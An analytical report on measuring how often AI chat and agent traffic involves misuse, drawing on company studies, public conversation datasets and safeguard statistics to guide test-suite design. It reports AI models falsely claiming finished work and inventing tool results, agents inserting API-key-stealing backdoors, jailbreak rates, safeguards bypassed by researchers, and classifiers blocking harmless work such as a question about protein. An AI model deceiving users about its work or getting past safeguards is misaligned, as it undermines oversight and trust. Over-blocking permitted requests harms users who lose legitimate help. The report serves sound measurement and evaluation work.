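Clio is poorly suited to finding rare misuse because it detects patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it could miss a single extreme case, and that it cannot be used to determine what a user intended or to prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

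### What outside researchers learned about misuse

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups research questions of their own choosing about its traffic, using Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied Claude.ai. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from individual users' accounts rather than business or API customers. The researchers saw only clusters and tallies, but their contracts allowed them to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

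Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, Oxford studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. None of them set out to measure misuse, but Stanford's early results matter for the benign part of a test suite. More than half of the conversations involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, such as on legal or financial questions. A suite whose benign requests are all trivial would therefore understate the harm of wrongful refusals.

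Misuse turned up anyway. Some clusters described people asking for help with prohibited activities, and Anthropic shared most of these with the researchers. It withheld the ones that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the exact shares of what it altered or removed:

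| Study | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic's announcement puts the share of categories and conversations that the company edited or held back at "less than 5%". This is not a misuse rate. The share of conversations involving misuse could be higher, because the researchers received most of the clusters that described violations, or lower, because a cluster's label may not fit every conversation in it.

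The Oxford figures omit one question. Anthropic dropped all the answers to it because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters. The appendix explains that a model required to answer a question for every conversation will do so even when it has no evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a model asked about each user's attitude toward running might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will report a problem in all of them. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

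Clusters can get alarming names even when the question is well phrased, because the model is instructed to slightly prefer names that make harmful behavior clear. Ordinary legal guidance may end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic strongly advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is, and suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

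Outsiders have little chance to catch these errors. Anthropic's own staff reword a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new dataset needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read directly. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic has since published the clusters from all three studies. A test designer can use them to see what kinds of misuse occur, but not how often.

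### Disallowed replies in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues measured and published how often ChatGPT misbehaved in real use, to check their forecasts of how new models would behave. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each sampled conversation against a written description of each kind of misbehavior. The samples were about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from August to November 2025 and about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table gives the number of disallowed replies per 100,000 assistant turns.

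| Kind of disallowed reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | – | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | – | 5.2 |
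| Extremism | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 3.7 |

The GPT-5.4 column adds up to 311.5. One reply can fall into several categories, so the total share of disallowed replies is between 0.11%, the rate for sexual content alone, and 0.31%, the sum of all the categories.

These are rates of bad replies, and the rate of harmful requests could be far higher. The violent wrongdoing category counts only cases in which the model complied. If GPT-5.4 complied with 5% of such requests, 15.9 bad replies per 100,000 turns would mean 318 requests. If it complied with 0.5%, there would be 3,180. The paper does not give the compliance rate in real traffic, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. Help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than half between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which could mean that fewer people asked or that the model refused more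 often.

Williams and colleagues also tracked dishonesty. GPT-5.4 presented information as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise in 322.3 of every 100,000 turns, more than all the categories of disallowed content combined. It falsely reported finishing work in 259.1 turns per 100,000 and misstated or invented tool results in 206.8. Dishonesty can follow an innocent request, so a test suite made up only of harmful requests would miss most of it. False reports about tools and finished work are especially harmful in an agent.

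The rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample left out:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- OpenAI's own employees

It also included only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, so excluding those chats would make the published rates too low. Business users may be better behaved than the public, so excluding them would make the rates too high for the company's traffic as a whole. Leaving out attachments removes cases where the harmful material is in a document the user supplied. The rates are a weak guide for agents because the data excludes both Codex and the API.

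Two weeks in March may not be typical either. In earlier GPT-5 models, the rate for the median category varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model, during those deployments, so changes in what users asked were not the only cause of the variation.

### Suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

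For a few sensitive topics, OpenAI has also estimated how often users' messages raise the problem in the first place. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives these initial estimates:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
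| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, but these ratios are unreliable for converting one share into the other. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people also appear in more than one row.

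OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in method can change the result a lot. It accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If 10 messages in 100,000 truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 will add about 10 false alarms, doubling the count.

A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts is usually not misusing it, so a high rate of such messages would not make the traffic more malicious. But a bad answer can do severe harm. A test suite that sorts requests only by whether the user intends harm would group these messages with requests for recipes and bug fixes. Messages about suicidal thoughts need a separate stratum, with replies graded on whether they were safe and helpful as well as on whether the model refused.

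According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the October shares still held, about 1.35 million of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 630,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The update describes new safeguards and new ways of testing long conversations but gives no new rates. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, published in October 2026.

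### Conversations that could mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often conversations with Claude could disempower people. By their definition, a conversation does this if it leaves people with false beliefs, leads them to adopt moral judgments that are not really their own, or gets them to act against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they do afterwards.

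They started with about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of distortion. For beliefs, a mild case is one where Claude lets a small factual error pass, while in a severe case it confirms a delusion or makes up information. For actions, a mild case might be a user asking whether to send a message now, and a severe one a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

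| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The team also looked for conditions that might make the problem worse. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and about 1 in 1,200 showed severe emotional attachment to Claude.

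The severe rates depend on where the model draws the line between moderate and severe. When Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. Moderate distortion of beliefs is about five times as common as severe distortion, so if the model wrongly rated 10% of the moderate cases severe, they would make up about half of everything it rated severe. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates.

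In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that users had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had drafted for them. These figures are probably too low, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. An average over all of Claude.ai therefore doesn't describe a coding agent or a companion app. Someone testing either would do better to weight the rate for each topic by how often their own users raise it.

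The study can't be used to estimate how common malicious requests are, because the screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. The authors excluded these conversations because they thought a model shouldn't empower such users anyway.

To look at changes over time, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose. This may not reflect any change in ordinary traffic, because people choose which conversations to rate. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer other complaints to send in. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, so a company that looks for test cases among its complaints will miss many of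 these conversations.

### Why the rates can't be lined up

In all of these studies, most conversations showed none of the serious problems the researchers looked for. Where the researchers broke the results down by topic, the problems were concentrated in a few topics. All of the published rates come from individual users' chats and largely or entirely exclude business and API customers. OpenAI has published figures for both risky messages and bad replies on three topics, which may tempt readers to divide the bad replies by the risky messages to get a failure rate.

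| Topic | Messages showing signs, per 100,000 (October 2025) | Bad replies from GPT-5.4, per 100,000 (March 2026) | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 10 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% |

The last row can't be a failure rate because it exceeds 100%. The two counts come from different months and different slices of traffic, and they use different definitions. A reply can also encourage emotional reliance in a user who has shown no sign of it, which adds to the second column but not the first. The other two rows have the same defects, even though their results look plausible.

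Comparing companies is harder still. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 76 of every 100,000 Claude conversations, and GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or manic beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. One figure counts conversations and the other counts replies, so Claude's rate isn't necessarily 15 times higher. Suppose the average Claude conversation has ten replies. If each affected conversation contains one bad reply, Claude's rate is 7.6 per 100,000 replies, about 1.5 times GPT-5.4's. If each contains 30, which is possible because some of the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to 50 exchanges or more, the rate is 228, or 44 times GPT-5.4's. The categories also differ, since the Claude study also counts fabricated information as severe.

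Comparing the two products fairly would require applying the same questions, grader and unit of count to both companies' traffic. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can do this.

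## What public conversation datasets show and whom they leave out

Outside researchers can't run those prompts on a company's traffic, but they can obtain several large collections of real conversations and label them however they like. Other researchers can then check the results. But these collections include only people who agreed to let researchers record their chats or who published a chat themselves. Published estimates of the harmful share range from about 1% to about 6%, and much of the gap comes from differences in who is in the data and how researchers labelled it.

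### How researchers gathered the conversations

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT's models through the website Hugging Face in exchange for permission to publish users' chats without names. The first release holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025. It includes each user's country and a scrambled version of their internet address, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026).

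Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* from chatbot conversations that users had already made public by creating a link to them. They searched the Internet Archive for these links, opened each page in an automated browser and removed names, phone numbers and other personal details. The dataset has 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. About 72% came from ChatGPT and the rest from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, with only 946 from Claude.

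A newer dataset, *sharetrawl*, builds on ShareChat and had grown to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. Its maintainers also look for links on Reddit, Bluesky, GitHub and elsewhere. They started it because public datasets lag 6 to 12 months behind live traffic and often redact harmful output. They keep toxic replies but screen out child sexual abuse material, so nobody can use the dataset to estimate how common such material is. Researchers have to apply for access.

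The security company Knostic made a smaller collection of the same kind. *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Aharon, 2025) covers 13,455 public conversations from online archives.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Its million conversations with 25 models come from a demo page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models and vote for the better answer. Many of these people came to try out the models, so testing probably makes up a larger share of this dataset than of ordinary chat. Potts and Sudhof avoided such data because it puts users in the role of evaluators or attackers.

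### What share was harmful

The closest thing to a fair comparison uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which classifies one message at a time. Yan and colleagues ran it on ShareChat and compared their results with earlier ones for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | User messages flagged | Model replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

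The LMSYS figures are uncertain because *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the WildChat dataset, based them on 1,000 random examples. At about two turns each, those examples contain roughly 60 flagged user messages, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 2.3% and 3.8%. ShareChat's 2.9% falls inside that range.

Sexual content made up 88.51% of the flagged user messages in WildChat, or 5.4% of all user messages. Violence, hate, self-harm and everything else the classifier covers made up about 0.7% of all user messages. If someone used the combined 6% as the harmful share for a coding agent, most of that estimate would come from sexual content in WildChat.

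*sharetrawl* used two models in sequence to flag conversations. A cheap model read every conversation and passed anything even slightly suspicious to a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored it from 0 to 100. Opus gave 14,998 of the 243,997 conversations (6.15%) a score of 50 or more, the threshold for a flag. To test what the cheap model had missed, Opus also scored 2,000 of the conversations it had rejected, and flagged only one. This check shows that the cheap model missed little that Opus would have flagged, but it doesn't show that Opus is right, because the scores were not checked against human labels.

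About 6% of conversations are flagged in both WildChat and *sharetrawl*, but the flagged content is very different. In *sharetrawl*, the newer dataset, 84% of flagged conversations are labeled "misinformation" and 13% "sexual". Both flagging models read whole conversations, so a conversation may be flagged for the chatbot's reply rather than the user's request, for example if the chatbot invented an answer to an innocent question.

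The categories that matter most for severe harm are much smaller. Opus tagged 483 conversations (0.2%) as cyber and 326 (0.13%) as involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. These shares would still be large for ordinary traffic, but I would not assume they hold there, because people chose to publish these chats.

Aharon found a much lower rate. An automated classifier using keywords and context marked 0.94% of Knostic's conversations as sensitive or violating, and most of those were mild. Of the 49 that involved violence, the vast majority were about history, such as the World Wars, or science.

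### Why the shares differ

The choice of classifier alone can nearly triple the share of messages flagged. On the same two million messages in *sharetrawl*, a toxicity classifier called Detoxify flagged 1.69% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80%. Detoxify rates also depend on the cut-off. Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, while the newer dataset's maintainers required 0.5, so their rates aren't comparable.

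Different methods of counting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, can give very different rates. Aharon searched for text patterns typical of known tricks and found one attempt in 13,455 conversations, or 0.007%. Opus tagged 0.48% of the conversations in *sharetrawl* as jailbreaks, about 65 times that rate. The people in the two collections may have behaved differently, but a search for known patterns will also miss any trick that doesn't match them.

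Another part of the gap comes from whether messages or whole conversations are counted. The maintainers scored single messages with a similar pair of models and flagged 2.98%, about half the rate for whole conversations.

The overall flagged share in *sharetrawl* also depends on the mix of platforms. Grok supplies a third of the conversations and more than half of the flags. Its flagged share is 10.37%, against 4.13% for ChatGPT and 2.28% for Perplexity. Without Grok, the overall share falls from 6.15% to 4.1%. If the platforms had the same proportions as in ShareChat, it would be about 4.5%. The maintainers acknowledge that the mix depends on which links they can find, not on how many people use each product.

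Grok's higher rate doesn't prove that its users ask for worse things. Yan and colleagues found that Grok cites posts on the social network X far more than any other source, which may add to its misinformation flags. People may also be more likely to publish a Grok chat when it goes wrong.

#### People who choose what to publish

Aharon attributes the low rate in Knostic's data to self-censorship. People who know others may read a chat want to look intelligent and responsible, so they keep embarrassing chats private. *sharetrawl* warns of a different bias, since people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

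People's choices about what to share probably make some kinds of harmful content rarer in published chats and other kinds more common. Sexual conversations are 0.8% of the newer dataset, while sexual messages are 5.4% of WildChat, as we'd expect if people keep erotica to themselves. But people would readily post a chatbot's absurd claim about a politician. If selection works this way, no single correction factor can convert the harmful share of published chats into that of private ones. Each category would need its own factor, and nobody has measured these factors.

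#### People who trade their chats for free access

WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers would publish what they wrote. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes people behave better than they would in private, and they see ShareChat as having an advantage because its users weren't taking part in a study. But the same classifier flagged twice as many user messages in WildChat as in ShareChat, so if being watched did make people more careful, something else outweighed that effect.

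Anonymity is a likely reason. Someone who asks for erotica anonymously on a free research page risks less than someone who asks from a paid account. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that contrasts between the two datasets also reflect differences in geography and model versions. OpenAI may also have changed its classifier between the two analyses.

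Heavy users also distort WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that one person rewrote the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations, each of which counts as much as another person's only conversation. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, identifies other peculiarities, such as a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Researchers can limit the influence of heavy users by capping the number of conversations per internet address, though several people may share an address and one person may use several.

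#### Conversations removed before anyone counts

WildChat also comes in a non-toxic version, which excludes every conversation that classifiers flagged. An estimate of the harmful share from that version will be near zero, no matter how many harmful requests users actually made.

Researchers often remove more conversations. To study how often ChatGPT fails without the user noticing, Potts and Sudhof first excluded immediate refusals and chats tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions suited their question, but they mean that the finding that 63% of the remaining conversations contained some failure does not measure misuse. A test designer who reuses their sample will get very few harmful requests.

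### Fiction and the filter for work

Gupta and colleagues went through more than 500,000 English conversations in the first WildChat release and found that over a third involved making fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. A small group of very active users produced much of it. Some of these users, whom Gupta and colleagues call "infinite story demanders", asked for variations on one story for months.

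A company report about work can miss nearly all of this. When Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, it started with about a million conversations from one week and discarded every chat unrelated to work, according to Deep Ganguli, head of its societal impacts team, in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The best-known result, that 37.2% of queries concerned computing and mathematics, is therefore a share of work conversations, not of everything people asked Claude.

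In later data, from November 2025, the data explorer *Anthropic Economic Index* (2025) puts work at 46.0% of Claude.ai conversations, personal use at 34.7% and coursework at 19.3%. A filter that kept only work would have removed more than half of these conversations, or about a third if it counted coursework as work. Anthropic now reports personal use, so the omission is less serious than it was. Not all companies leave fiction out. The classification scheme that Ma and colleagues borrowed from a large study of ChatGPT has categories for writing fiction and for games and roleplay.

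WildChat almost certainly overstates fiction. In ShareChat, all writing and self-expression made up 18.2% of user requests. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of people in the United States. The largest of its 28 subjects is health, at about 10%, so unless the list splits fiction between several subjects, fiction can't be anywhere near a third of these conversations.

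The exact share matters less to a test designer than whether the agent will receive such requests. Fiction often contains violence, crime and sex that a classifier may flag, and some people present a request as fiction because the model would otherwise refuse it. Tests for an agent that helps people write therefore need a separate stratum for fiction, with both innocent and malicious cases, but tests for an agent that reconciles invoices can probably do without one.

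### Checking the companies' figures

*We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo's article for MIT Technology Review, quotes Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Companies choose what to release, and outsiders can't draw a fresh sample to check the results. The access that Anthropic gave three research groups only partly addresses this problem, because they saw summaries rather than conversations.

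In response, Reuel and Shayne Longpre led the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. The combined dataset, released in 2026, has 24,521 conversations (85,633 turns) between 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Because it includes conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, researchers can apply one set of categories to all of them, which the companies' separate reports don't allow.

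The Observatory is too small to measure rare harms. A type of request made in one in 1,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, and one made in one in 10,000 would appear only two or three times. Even 25 examples, spread over 52 models, would be too few to compare one model with another.

Pooling datasets doesn't cancel their biases either. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to three older public datasets, using the same model to label each. Users wanted the chatbot to generate content in 77.4% of WildChat conversations but 57.3% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They looked for information in 33.5% of WildChat conversations and 57.8% of those in ShareGPT, an earlier collection of shared chats. With gaps this wide, a pooled average depends heavily on how many conversations each source contributes.

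AI companies can sample at scale from all their traffic, including the chats that nobody would publish. *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes Google's first ATLAS report, which draws on 15 million conversations from over 150 countries and includes the Gemini API. Anthropic (2026) also breaks its January data down into consumer and business use. Public datasets contain hardly any business traffic, although businesses run many of the agents that a test designer cares about. Of the nine platforms in *sharetrawl*, only Manus is mainly an agent, and it supplies 2,126 conversations.

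Paid or volunteer panels may be the best way for outsiders to narrow the gap. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, which contain more than 1.1 million prompts and were obtained through a company that reimburses volunteers. Because participants hand over a history rather than a few favourite chats, researchers can work out how many people ever make a given kind of request and how often they make it. Showing off should distort panels less than it distorts shared links, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to sign up.

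These sources are mainly useful for their realistic requests, which a designer can sort into strata and weight using other evidence. None of them gives a share of harmful requests that the designer could safely copy into a test suite.

| Dataset | Population | Dates | Harmful share | Main bias | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who gave their chats for free access to ChatGPT's models | April 2023–July 2025 (4.8M release) | 6.05% of user messages in the first release (OpenAI Moderation), mostly sexual | Anonymous and very active users; much fiction | Realistic chat requests, including fiction and erotica |
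| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to model demonstration and comparison pages | 2023 | 3.08% of user messages in a small sample (OpenAI Moderation) | People testing models | Historical comparison; examples of tester traffic |
| ShareChat | People who published chats from five platforms | April 2023–October 2025 | 2.9% (OpenAI Moderation) or 4.1% (Detoxify) of user messages | Users choose what to show; mostly ChatGPT | Long, ordinary conversations for the benign strata |
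| sharetrawl | People who published chats from nine platforms | Mostly 2023–September 2026 | 6.15% of conversations (Claude Opus 4.8), mostly misinformation | Outrageous chats; a third from Grok | Recent harmful examples; trying out classifiers |
| Knostic's collection | People who published chats in online archives | Published 2025 | 0.94% of conversations (keywords and context) | Self-censorship; a method that may miss much | A reminder of how low a rate can come out |

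## What is known about requests to agents

The share of chat requests that are harmful is a poor guide to the share for agents, because agents have different users, do different work and can take instructions from sources other than the user. Anthropic has published a study of nearly a million agent actions and several figures on how often its safeguards interrupt people's work. Both can help test designers, but neither gives the share of requests to agents that are harmful.

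### Why chat rates don't carry over

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of the sessions, people were writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% went to operating software, 14% to planning or exploring, and 13% to data analysis and documents. A coding tool is far more useful to someone who wants working malware than to someone who wants erotica or companionship, which cause many of the problems in chat. The harmful share could be higher or lower than in chat, but it will almost certainly consist of different kinds of requests.

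The mix of work also changes quickly. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. A test suite with October's proportions would have been out of date by April. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

One request to an agent can lead to many actions. In Claude Code, each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent can therefore do harm that nobody requested, for example if a user asks for a faster database and the agent deletes records that other people need. Even a perfect count of harmful requests would miss such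 cases, so a test suite also needs benign tasks in which the agent could do damage.

Prompts from people who seemed expert at their task each led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices. If skilled attackers resemble other experts, each of their requests will lead to more than twice as many actions as a novice's, so counting requests will understate their share of the harmful activity.

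Attackers can also split harmful work into steps that look innocent. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. But according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), business customers will be able to store this data on cloud infrastructure they control and will by default do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. These arrangements protect customers' privacy but make it harder for Anthropic to sample all of its agent traffic and have people check the labels.

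### A million tool calls

For an agent study published in February 2026, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the call's context, including the conversation up to that point. Risk scores ranged from 1, if nothing bad would follow from a mistake, to 10, if the action could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores were low when the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and higher when it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

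The vast majority of calls were low-risk. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of actions.

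The 73% is best read as a maximum. The researchers checked Claude's judgments and found that it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no person involved, but that it sometimes counted a person who wasn't there. At least a quarter of the calls therefore probably had nobody involved at that point, although someone may have reviewed the results later. People appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown software flaws without help.

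Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A test suite would misrepresent many real sessions if a simulated user approved every action, or if nobody ever intervened.

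Anthropic gives these examples of clusters with a high average risk:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as legitimate features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
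| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Only the backdoors look malicious, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. The rest are ordinary jobs in which a mistake could hurt someone. The risk score measures how bad an action's consequences could be, not whether anyone meant harm, so the share of high-risk calls can't be used as the share of harmful requests. For example, a cluster of red-team exercises in stealing credentials had an average risk of 3.3, below that of deploying bug fixes. Claude may have scored these lower because it recognized them as exercises. Either way, sorting the clusters by risk would not separate malicious requests from legitimate ones.

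Averages can also hide severe cases. If 990 calls in a cluster score 1 and ten score 10, the cluster's average is 1.09. The system drops small clusters, so an attack by a single customer might not appear. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

Anthropic can't join API calls into sessions, so it can't see how single actions add up, and nobody can convert the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible into a share of tasks. If every task had 40 calls, about 27% of tasks would contain at least one irreversible call if those calls were scattered at random, but only 0.8% would if they all came from tasks made up entirely of irreversible calls.

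Counting tool calls also over-represents long workflows. If coding tasks take 40 calls each and all other tasks take five, coding can account for half of the calls but only 11% of the tasks. This study is therefore not a reason to make coding half of a test suite that scores whole tasks.

### How often safeguards step in

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one triggers, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Early data that Anthropic published that day showed fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers Fable sessions in general, not only agent sessions. Since it was published at launch, it presumably describes testers and early customers, whose work may have differed from that of other users.

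An average like this can be far off for a particular agent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since. It suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't state how much more often. Since agents do so much coding, the trigger rate in agent sessions probably rose.

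Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet tell dangerous ones from the rest reliably enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85% in testing. After the update, users could ask about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the other model.

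In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The share of sessions affected need not fall by the same amount. If 4% of sessions used to have five interventions each, a 60% cut could leave 4% of sessions with two each, or 1.6% with five each. Part of the expected drop comes from a rule change that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities.

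Anthropic also says the September change blocks 60% fewer false positives. If both statements describe the same traffic, correct interventions either also fell by about 60% or were a negligible part of the total. In the second case, nearly everything the cyber safeguards stopped in Claude Code would have been harmless.

Neither the August nor the September announcement gives a new share of sessions. Readers can't calculate one from the original 5% and the published cuts, because Anthropic hasn't said how the triggers divided between biology, cyber and distillation, or how much the July classifier added.

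Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that Fable 5.2 still has strong cyber and biology safeguards. It also points to recently expanded programs that let vetted organizations use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. As legitimate security researchers and biologists move to Mythos, a smaller share of requests to Fable should trigger its safeguards, even if attackers behave as before.

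#### Complaints about blocked work

Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

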